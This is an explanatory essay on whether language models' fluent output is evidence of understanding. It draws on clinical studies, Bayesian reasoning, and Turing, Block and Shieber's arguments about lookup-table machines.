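# Is fluent language evidence of understanding?

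## What counts as understanding, and what counts as evidence of it

Fluent output is text or speech that is grammatical, coherent and appropriate to the question. People ordinarily take it as a sign that the speaker understands the subject, and this inference works well enough when the speaker is a person. Philosophers have disputed for decades whether it also holds for machines. The question became practical once language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could produce fluent output on almost any subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers remain deeply divided on whether such a model understands what it reads and writes.

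*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a doctor who consults a language model about a perplexing case. Suppose the reply names a disease, explains why the symptoms fit and recommends a treatment, all in the assured prose of a good consultant. The doctor must decide how far to trust it, so she would like to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected or is only repeating medical language. Queloz and Beckmann argue that she cannot avoid this question, whatever words she uses for it.

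She cannot safely ignore all such advice or accept all of it. If she ignores it, her patients will miss correct diagnoses. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. (The task was to give a second opinion, not to manage patients in real time, as Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.) If she accepts all of it, she will repeat the model's errors. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* offered 44 physicians ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right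 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for colleagues who received sound advice, although everyone had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the danger a "fluency trap", which goes a little beyond the result, because the researchers varied the correctness of the advice and not its fluency. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent wording makes doctors more likely to believe advice.

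A language model first splits the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a list of numbers that encodes its possible meanings. An operation called attention then adjusts each list to fit the surrounding text, so that "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation, building the reply one token at a time. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in vast quantities of text, most of it from the internet. They then train it to follow instructions, to give the kinds of answer that human raters prefer and, in reasoning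 models, to work through a problem in writing before responding. This description leaves the doctor's question open. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective need not produce simple processing, and they compare it with evolution, which produced social bonds by selecting for survival and reproduction.

### Accounts of understanding

Philosophers often start from the idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together, and that this comes in degrees, but their accounts soon diverge. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues offer a framework for sorting these accounts. They begin by making the question more exact, in the form "Does system S understand target T?" In the doctor's case, S could be the model alone or the model plus a searchable library of clinical guidelines. T could be medical English, this one disease, or the physiology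 behind it. Answering yes for one pairing of S and T doesn't settle the answer for the others.

The framework has two core accounts. On the model-based account, understanding consists in having an inner model of the subject, such as representations or algorithms that mirror its structure. A physician, for example, can picture how a blocked duct affects the liver. On the ability-based account, understanding consists in being able to do things like answer questions, solve problems, and say what would have happened had things been different. Each account has a weakness that the other helps address. A problem for the model-based account is that a student whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it hardly seems to understand it. A problem for the ability-based account is that it is hard to infer a general ability from observed performances, and looking inside the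 system can help with this.

Either account can include further requirements. One is a causal history that connects the system to its target in the right way. Chen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that sorts a picture into "class 949". On this view, the output is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind. The other is experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother says that her 13-year-old daughter has no idea yet what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misunderstands the word.

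To show how much hangs on the choice, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes the distance from a physical law:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On one test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. EQUATION can do worse on the times in LOOK-UP's table because the formula leaves out air resistance, while the table records what happened.

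Two imaginary scientists accept these figures but still disagree. Dr Benchmark ranks LOOK-UP higher, holding that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode applies a model-based account and ranks EQUATION higher, because it contains the relation between time and distance, which the table holds only implicitly, if at all. Ability-based accounts need not rank LOOK-UP higher, though. If the table covers only whole seconds and someone asks about 2.5 seconds, LOOK-UP has no entry, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. On an ability-based account that counts success on new cases, EQUATION therefore ranks higher too, so Dr Benchmark's ranking depends on a narrow choice of test.

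The further requirements are less decisive. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct causal link to falling objects, and someone who thinks causal history matters might credit it with a little understanding of those particular falls, though hardly of gravity. The example doesn't specify where EQUATION came from. A requirement of experience doesn't separate the two programs, though it may help explain why people deny understanding to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. LOOK-UP resembles a larger imaginary machine described by Ned Block, which converses from stored replies. Both programs differ importantly from the doctor's model because Chen and colleagues stipulated what is inside them, whereas nobody designed the inner workings of a language model line by line.

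### Constitutive and evidential claims

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode agree about the scores but disagree about what a score is. The constitutive claim is that understanding consists in behaving in a certain way. The weaker, evidential claim is that behaving in that way makes understanding more likely. Both claims have a history in discussions of the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* contrasts two readings of the test. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, which the article traces to James Moor (1976), success is evidence that the machine reproduces relevant features of a thinking human's brain.

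The two claims differ on how much a machine's inner workings matter. Suppose engineers open a system that has behaved impeccably and find an enormous lookup table. On the constitutive claim, the system still understands, provided its behaviour really does extend as far as the claim requires. On the evidential claim, the discovery can be reason to drop the conclusion that the system understands, because the table explains the behaviour without any understanding.

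However, the constitutive claim does not justify the doctor in trusting a model after one good answer. Any plausible version of the claim concerns how a system would behave over a wide range of questions, most of which nobody has asked, and she has seen a single reply. A high score on a medical benchmark gives her a larger sample, but she must still infer from it how the model would answer other questions. Queloz and Beckmann note that a model can reach 95% while relying heavily on shortcuts and superficial cues, and her patient is by assumption an unusual one. In the clinical cases that *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used, most of the models tested did about as well as clinicians on plain versions, yet the models' recommendations shifted with surface changes in how the patient presented. So every account of understanding, including those that make it a matter of behaviour, must address what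 counts as evidence of it.

The same performance can also be strong evidence from one source and weak evidence from another. Chen and colleagues discuss the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. A high mark is a good sign in a graduate because in people it tends to accompany relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored in the top 10%, but it had no experience of legal practice, and the exam may not measure in a model the general ability it measures in a person.

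### How far a fluent answer should shift opinion

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states in plain terms, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output given understanding) / P(output given no understanding)

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are those the doctor would have given before she read the reply, and the posterior odds are those she should give afterwards. The fraction on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. The likelihood ratio accounts for these competitors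 in its denominator.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a system that understands the disease would give a fluent answer with probability 0.9. If the only alternative is a crude program that strings medical terms together, it might produce an equally fluent answer once in a thousand tries, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. If the alternative is a system trained on an immense body of human writing to continue it as people would, we should expect fluency with or without understanding. If such a system would give a fluent answer without understanding with probability 0.6, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

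| Probability of understanding before the answer | After it, if the alternative is a crude program | After it, if the alternative is a trained imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 99% | 14% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 60% |

The doctor may not know which alternative she faces. The bottom of the fraction is then an average over the alternatives, weighted by how likely each is. Even a small chance of an imitator lowers the ratio sharply. If she thinks that a system without understanding would be a crude program 99 times in 100 and an imitator once, the ratio falls from 900 to about 129. If she thinks the two are equally likely, it falls to about 3.

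She also can't restore the evidence just by asking for more prose. If ten answers were independent and each had a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be about 58. But they aren't independent, because a system that can imitate a consultant in one paragraph can very probably do it in the next, so the later paragraphs add little evidence.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, in discussing consciousness, that developers design and train language models to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation, which gives the models' behaviour a competing explanation that animals' behaviour lacks. The same point applies to understanding, but it does not establish the figure of 0.6. A believer in machine understanding can reply that nothing could keep giving apt answers to hard and unfamiliar medical questions without some grasp of medicine, so the true figure for such answers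 is far lower. A sceptic will say that it is higher because the training text contains so much medicine. Much of the argument about language models is in effect about this number and which outputs would lower it.

### Posturing, intelligence and consciousness

Posturing is output that gives the impression of a competence its producer lacks, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) observes that calling a system's behaviour "mimicry" already assumes that the system is only imitating. Calling it "posturing" carries the same risk, because the word assumes that the system lacks the competence and so cannot be used as evidence that the competence is missing.

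*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how an impression of competence can influence experts. In the study, 46 physicians used an assistant that answers dermatology questions and displays its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician was initially right and the assistant was wrong, physicians who saw no support in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source backed the assistant kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supportive-looking citations at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, a wrong answer with a citation that seems to back it is posturing in the sense defined here, even though no one set out to mislead.

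Neither a correct answer nor a bad explanation is enough to show whether a model is posturing. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) describes a rare neurological case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a condition that most of the participating physicians had missed, but its stated reasoning was incoherent and could not support the diagnosis. The model may have guessed well, or it may have reached the answer by sound reasoning that its written explanation did not reflect.

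Understanding also differs from intelligence and consciousness. Intelligence is a general capacity to learn and solve problems, whereas understanding is always of something in particular. A gifted first-year medical student is intelligent but does not yet understand kidney failure. Consciousness is having experiences at all. A patient in pain is conscious but may understand nothing about the disease causing it. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding *requires* consciousness. Chen and colleagues illustrate the case that it does with the fact that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth. A person can know this figure and reason with it, but seeing the Sun and the Earth represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn seems to add something that perhaps only a being with experiences can have. A doctor can probably make a diagnosis without settling whether understanding requires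 consciousness. Chen and colleagues expect experience to matter more for understanding another person, as when a therapist tries to understand a patient's grief.

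## The case for judging minds by what they say

The idea that apt speech is a sign of a mind is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. The first test was language. He allowed that a machine could utter words, even words that matched what was happening to its body, but he thought it inconceivable that a machine could vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second test was the range of tasks it could do. He argued that a machine might outdo people at some tasks but would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from understanding.

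Descartes held that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought no machine could have enough parts for all the situations of life. In Bayesian terms, he put the probability that something without reason could converse aptly at practically zero, so one open-ended conversation would be enough to show that the speaker had reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Turing test points out that someone who shares his view of speech, and then meets a machine that can talk, has evidence that machines can think.

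### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator (for example, he might say his hair is long), while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

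Turing proposed the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering the original question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. The game also separates intellectual from physical abilities, since the machine doesn't have to look human. The interrogator can ask about almost anything, and in Turing's sample exchange asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the solution to a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the reply to the sum is 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Slow answers and mistakes can help a machine pass for a person.

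Turing's account of digital computers also undermines Descartes's argument about parts. A digital computer doesn't need a new part for each new action, only new instructions. With enough storage and speed, it can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. Even the Manchester computer of the time had about 10^50,000 possible states. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking that no machine could hold a conversation, though it doesn't show that a computer could.

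### Jefferson's sonnet and the polite convention

In 1949 the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had set a harder condition. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. His condition covers what causes the poem as well as the poem itself. Language models can now write sonnets, and Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) asks whether ChatGPT's ability to produce one on demand makes it intelligent.

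Turing's first reply was that if nothing a machine says can count as evidence of feeling, the only way to be sure that it thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, which leads to solipsism, the view that one can know only one's own mind. People avoid this by adopting what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to give up the objection rather than become solipsists.

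His second reply was that we can already use an oral examination to find out whether someone understands a poem or has only memorised it. He imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, the examiner says, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. To answer like this, a machine needs to handle metre, what people find flattering, and what a phrase normally suggests. Each question also depends on the last answer, so a memorised speech would soon fail.

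In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport (2026) doubts that such answers always explain what they seem to explain. A colleague of his asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about Vera T. Sós, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked how anyone could know that this was the real reason and not just more plausible text. This is a good objection to treating the answer as a report of how the model works. It is a weaker objection to Turing's examination, because a poet who understands metre may still choose "summer's day" by ear and only later work out why "spring day" fails.

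The first reply is weaker than the second. It shows that we can't demand certainty about machines when we do without it for people, but not that the evidence is equally good in both cases. I know that other people have brains like mine and grew up much as I did, and the polite convention may depend on these similarities.

### A definition or a sign

Some defenders of the Turing test claim that conversing intelligently is what intelligence is, not just evidence of it. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* illustrates their view with fluency in Italian. If Pietro has spoken perfect Italian for an hour, it is silly to say that he is faking his fluency, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Their opponents see intelligent conversation as more like the symptoms of an infection, which a patient can have without the germ.

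Turing's text better fits a weaker claim, that success in the game is strong evidence of thinking but not a logical guarantee of it. He considered the objection that a machine might think in a way very different from people and so fail the game. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not worry us if a machine succeeds. So he did not treat success as necessary for thinking, as a definition would require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as saying that success gives us good grounds for crediting a machine with intelligence of our kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, similarly takes Turing's approach to be ordinary science, since thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects. Turing's comparison of the game with an oral examination also supports this reading, because examiners sometimes pass the wrong candidate.

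Konigsberg (2026) argues in *Beyond Behavior* that Turing was deciding which kinds of evidence are relevant to intelligence, and that this decision has constrained AI research ever since. Turing's imitation game hides everything except text from the judge. This sensibly stops the judge from marking a machine down for its appearance, but it also hides how the machine produced the text.

### What a short conversation can sample

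A conversation shows only a few of the things a person can do, but in 1985 Dennett explained why it could still be strong evidence. He attributed to Turing the "quick-probe" assumption that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

Dennett compared this with a test for great cities. Suppose we call a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that offers all of this will almost certainly offer much more, so the test is a quick way to find out about many things it doesn't check, even though nobody thinks these things are what make a city great.

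Simple arithmetic shows why open-ended questions are so demanding. Suppose a machine can give a good answer to a fraction p of the questions that a judge might ask. If the judge picks n questions independently and at random, the probability that it answers all of them well is:

P(no failures) = pⁿ

A machine that can handle 90% of the questions a judge might ask has only about a 0.5% chance of handling 50 in a row. Success on all 50 is therefore good evidence of a very wide range of abilities, but only if the judge asks questions from across that range, since small talk tests very little of it.

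French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that judges could also ask about the associations people build up over a lifetime, such as how well an invented word would suit a breakfast cereal. French concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. This conclusion depends on a machine having no other way to pick up those associations, but a language model might learn them from its training text, which includes an enormous amount of writing by people who have them.

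The great-city test also shows how the inference can fail. A small town that wanted to pass could hire musicians, athletes and a chef, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test* applies the same thought to machines. If engineers built a system to track rats across a city and it unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be very impressive. Passing would show much less if they had designed the system to pass. Dennett's best defence is that a town can prepare for four items, but nobody can prepare a separate trick for every possible question. Language models complicate this defence because their training prepares them to continue almost any text, so one general skill at imitation might replace all the separate tricks.

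The quick-probe argument also relies on abilities going together. In people they often do, but *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that in AI they may not. According to the paper, excellent performance on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify assuming broad abilities, and an obvious mistake doesn't rule out outstanding general intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers broad abilities from an exam score, but less so for a judge who can move from poetry to chess to plumbing and test those abilities directly.

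### The argument from equal treatment

The best-known recent version of Turing's case appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that current language models have general intelligence, which they describe informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. From the passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes and the account by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego, their argument runs roughly as follows:

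1. We judge that other people are intelligent from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates.
2. The same inference applies to machines. To demand more of a machine than of a person is to apply a double standard.
3. The evidence comes in three tiers. The first is literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries.
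4. Language models have reached the first two tiers, and we don't require the third of people, since very few would meet it.
5. So language models have general intelligence.

The tiers make this argument stronger than one based on conversation alone. GPT-4.5 had already done well on the first tier, since judges in a 2025 trial took it for the human 73% of the time. But Chen, Belkin and colleagues don't need to rely much on that result, because a system can't solve hard problems in several fields through charm alone.

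Their conclusion is about intelligence, and it doesn't follow that a model understands any given subject. On an ability-based account, though, the second tier is also evidence of understanding, because a system that can solve a wide range of new problems in physics has much of what understanding physics requires.

In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that the definition measures machines by what humans can do, yet Chen, Belkin and colleagues dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do, they need another reason to leave it out. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question more than the answer. These criticisms mostly concern what "general intelligence" should mean, and a more careful definition might meet them, but the second premise is harder to repair.

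### What a speaker's origin changes

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying at Daily Nous and again at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, denies that treating people and machines differently is a double standard. When we judge that another person is intelligent, we also know that the speaker has an ordinary human brain, and we think that they are doing something similar to what we do, in a similar way. Maudlin says that anyone who infers the best explanation of some behaviour should use all the relevant information available, including this.

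He compares this to buying fruit in a grocery store, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a plant. If a shopper knew that many people had worked hard to make things that only look like fruit, and that some of these might be on the shelf, a quick look would no longer be enough. Convincing fakes make a quick look weaker evidence, just as the possibility of a trained imitator makes a fluent answer weaker evidence of understanding.

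Maudlin does not restrict the inference to humans, either. He would find it much more plausible for a silicon-based alien, which had presumably evolved somewhat as we did, than for a computer that engineers had built. This weakens an example from Chen, Belkin and colleagues, who say that people would credit a bodiless alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio. People probably would, but they would also assume that nobody had trained the alien on human conversation.

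In a 1948 passage that Rapaport quotes, Turing similarly wrote that one person might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because the second had discovered the rules of its behaviour. He took this to show that our judgements of intelligence depend partly on our own state of mind. Maudlin argues that changing one's judgement after discovering the rules can be good reasoning.

The odds formula can represent both sides if we include what we already know about the speaker's origin:

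posterior odds = prior odds given origin × P(output given understanding and origin) / P(output given no understanding and origin)

Maudlin is right that the origin belongs in the formula and can change both terms, but the result for a machine need not always be low. Suppose we start with a 10% probability that a speaker, whether a person or a language model, understands some branch of medicine. This figure and the others here are invented.

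| Speaker and evidence | Probability if it understands | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, apt conversation | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | 91% |
| Language model, apt conversation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Language model, solves new expert problems | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 85% |

The first two rows support Maudlin, because a person would find it hard to bluff, while the language model has the same figures as the trained imitator in the doctor's case. The third row shows how Chen, Belkin and colleagues can reply. If the problems are hard and new, a system without understanding should rarely solve them, whatever its origin. A sceptic who thinks the training text contained many similar problems might put the chance of this at 0.2 instead of 0.01, and the probability of understanding afterwards would be only 22%. Experiments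 can help settle which figure is more accurate.

When another commenter asked Maudlin whether sufficiently good output could ever persuade him on its own, he said no, because a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same output without any intelligence. The table example shows that good output doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, but not how likely an unintelligent system that someone could really build is to produce it. Maudlin adds that language models prove such systems can be of a practical size. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question he is debating with Chen, Belkin and colleagues.

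The fruit comparison also favours Maudlin. A synthetic apple can't have grown on a plant, because that is a fact about its history, but it could nourish us as well as a real one, and we could find out by testing it. Understanding is like having grown on a plant if it requires a certain causal history, but if it is an ability, it is more like being nourishing, and knowing something's origin is only a reason to test it more carefully.

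The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects weighing explanations at all. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that a stage magician isn't doing real magic, however good the trick, because we know the kind of methods magicians use. Feser argues that computers likewise process symbols without any sensitivity to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. In the odds formula, this amounts to prior odds of zero, which no likelihood ratio can raise. The position is consistent, but it depends entirely on the claim about symbols and meaning, which needs its own argument.

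### Rapaport's three claims

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass the Turing test.
3. Current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think.

A stochastic parrot is a system that strings words together according to their probabilities, without regard to meaning. Maudlin would reject the first claim, and Chen, Belkin and colleagues would reject the third. Rapaport argues that the first two claims are less clear than they look.

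On the second claim, Rapaport says in his 2026 revision that there is no such thing as *the* Turing test. He borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users, whom he calls credulous judges, chat with a model, notice nothing odd and accept it as they would accept a person. Incredulous judges are experts who look for weaknesses and compare the model with an ideally intelligent human. He thinks that models pass with credulous judges but have not generally passed with incredulous ones. On the first claim, he takes Turing to have been describing how we come to judge that something is intelligent, not what makes it so. On this reading, a pass shows only that the judge takes the machine to be intelligent. A model can therefore pass with credulous judges and still not think, which resolves the contradiction.

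This works as a solution to the puzzle, but it gives up the inference that Descartes and Turing wanted to draw. It also has trouble with its own standard. Rapaport says that judges respond only to output and that the processes behind it are irrelevant to their verdict. Yet his list of features for incredulous judges to look for includes asking questions out of real curiosity, and drawing inferences by means of a reasoning module. He grants that models ask questions and seem to draw inferences, and then doubts whether they do so in the right way. A judge who sees only text can't settle that doubt. (He also warns that parts of the list may already be out of date, because models improve so quickly.)

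Rapaport advises being sceptical of all output, from people as well as machines, and worrying less about whether models are really intelligent. He gives the example of a Google summary that merged two men named David Alan Grier, an actor and a professor, a mistake he caught by checking further. The doctor with a perplexing case can't always check before she has to act, so she still needs some idea of how likely the model is to be right about a patient unlike any in its training data.

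## A machine that answers from a stored list

A machine could in principle answer every question sensibly without working anything out, if somebody had anticipated every question and stored a reply to each. Maudlin relied on this possibility when he said that good output alone could never persuade him. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, traces the idea to 1956, when the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy raised it as a drawback of Turing's proposal. They wrote that a machine with a suitable "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing without doing what people ordinarily mean by thinking. They gave the point only a few sentences, and Ned Block developed it into a full argument 25 years later.

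### Block's argument

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is nothing more than having the right dispositions to behave. Block first makes the view as strong as he can. A definition that relies on a judge is weak, because judges can be gullible or can mark down an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. So Block drops the judge and grants behaviourists that a "sensible" reply can be defined in purely behavioural terms. He also replaces dispositions with capacities, since someone who is playing dumb isn't disposed to answer sensibly but still could.

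On the resulting definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. The system must be able to handle everything the judge might have typed, as well as what the judge did type. (By "intelligence" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.)

He then describes a machine that meets the definition:

1. Take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
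2. Keep only the strings that read as conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. A huge team of programmers does this in advance. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
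4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

In a variant, the programmers write just one reply to each possible remark, so the conversations form a branching tree and the machine only has to follow the branches. Philosophers now call the machine "Blockhead" (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). It looks up its replies in a conversation, as LOOK-UP looked up its answers about falling objects.

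Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. So a system can have the whole capacity without being intelligent, which means that intelligence can't consist in that capacity. Two systems could respond identically in every possible situation, and one could be intelligent and the other not, because of how they produce their responses. Block calls this view psychologism.

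Block argues in a footnote that the machine's lack of intelligence doesn't depend on people having written its lines. It would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. Psychologism also doesn't require an intelligent being to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychology turns out to be very different from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing replies.

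Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" of processing that his machine lacks. He doesn't need to, because a single clear counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But a language model's processing is neither as simple as searching a list nor the same as ours, and without a fuller account of richness, we can't use his argument to decide whether it is rich enough.

### How large the table would be

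Suppose the judge opens with a message of 500 characters. A keyboard offers 95 characters, counting the space, so there are 95^500 possible strings, or about 7 × 10^988. Nearly all of them are gibberish. English is so predictable that each further character carries only about one bit of information, as much as the toss of a coin. The number of messages that the judge might plausibly send is therefore about:

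2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every atom could hold one reply, storing the replies to this first message would take about 3 × 10^70 universes. A second message of the same length would square the number of entries, to about 10^301.

Other assumptions give even larger numbers. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge mostly to 10,000 common words and still counts 3.3 × 10^367 possible messages. An hour with 50 exchanges would then need more than 10^18,000 entries. (He gives 10^17,500, a slip that makes no difference to his argument.)

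Block replies that the size doesn't matter. If behaviourism is a claim about what intelligence is, a machine that is merely conceivable can refute it. He also considers a behaviourist who adds to the definition that the system must not need storage or search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He says this change abandons behaviourism, because the new condition is about what happens inside the machine.

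Both replies count against the constitutive claim but have little bearing on the evidential one. The doctor wants to know what probably produced the answer on her screen, and she can rule out a stored list because the machine holding it would have to be larger than the universe.

### Passing the test as statistical proof

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing a Turing test therefore can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that a pass would rule the machine out if we assume only that the machine must fit inside the universe.

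He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering random challenges. Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks of dots and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself because comparing them would take too long. Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its dots, and asks Peter which one she started from. If the networks differ, he can work it out. If they are the same, the shuffled copy matches both, and he can only guess. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Victoria never gets a proof in the ordinary sense, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by adding rounds.

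In a Turing test, the judge sets the challenges. Suppose we say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge picks k sequences at random, and the system copes with at least three quarters of them. The probability that a system without the general capacity would do this well is less than:

e^(−k/16)

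This chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. We can therefore use a modest sample to learn about a huge number of conversations that nobody has held.

This is what catches a machine that relies on memory. Storing replies to the judge's actual questions would take little space, but the programmers don't know which questions the judge will pick. To cope with half of the possible sequences, they must store replies to half of them, and the number of sequences doubles with every extra bit the judge types. A machine with room for S bits can therefore last for only about log₂ S bits of the judge's side of the conversation. Shieber allows the universe 10^200 bits, which he considers a large overestimate:

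log₂(10^200) ≈ 664

At one bit per character, this limit is about 130 words, or 40 seconds of speech. A system with a general capacity for longer conversations can't be getting its replies from a complete table. The limit hardly depends on the estimate of how much the universe can store. If the universe could hold 10^1,200 bits, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. The machine has to fetch each reply from memory, and no signal can travel faster than light, so most of a universe-sized table would be too far away to use. The argument also requires no assumption about the size of the universe. For a machine one mile in radius that stores a terabit in every cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

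The calculation assumes that the judge draws questions at random from everything one could ask. Real judges greet the machine and ask about its hobbies, and a stored list that covers such questions could last much longer than 40 seconds. Shieber compares this to a "cooked" demonstration, in which the questioner keeps to topics the system can handle. Someone reading only the transcript can't tell that this has happened, so a published conversation is weaker evidence than one we conducted ourselves.

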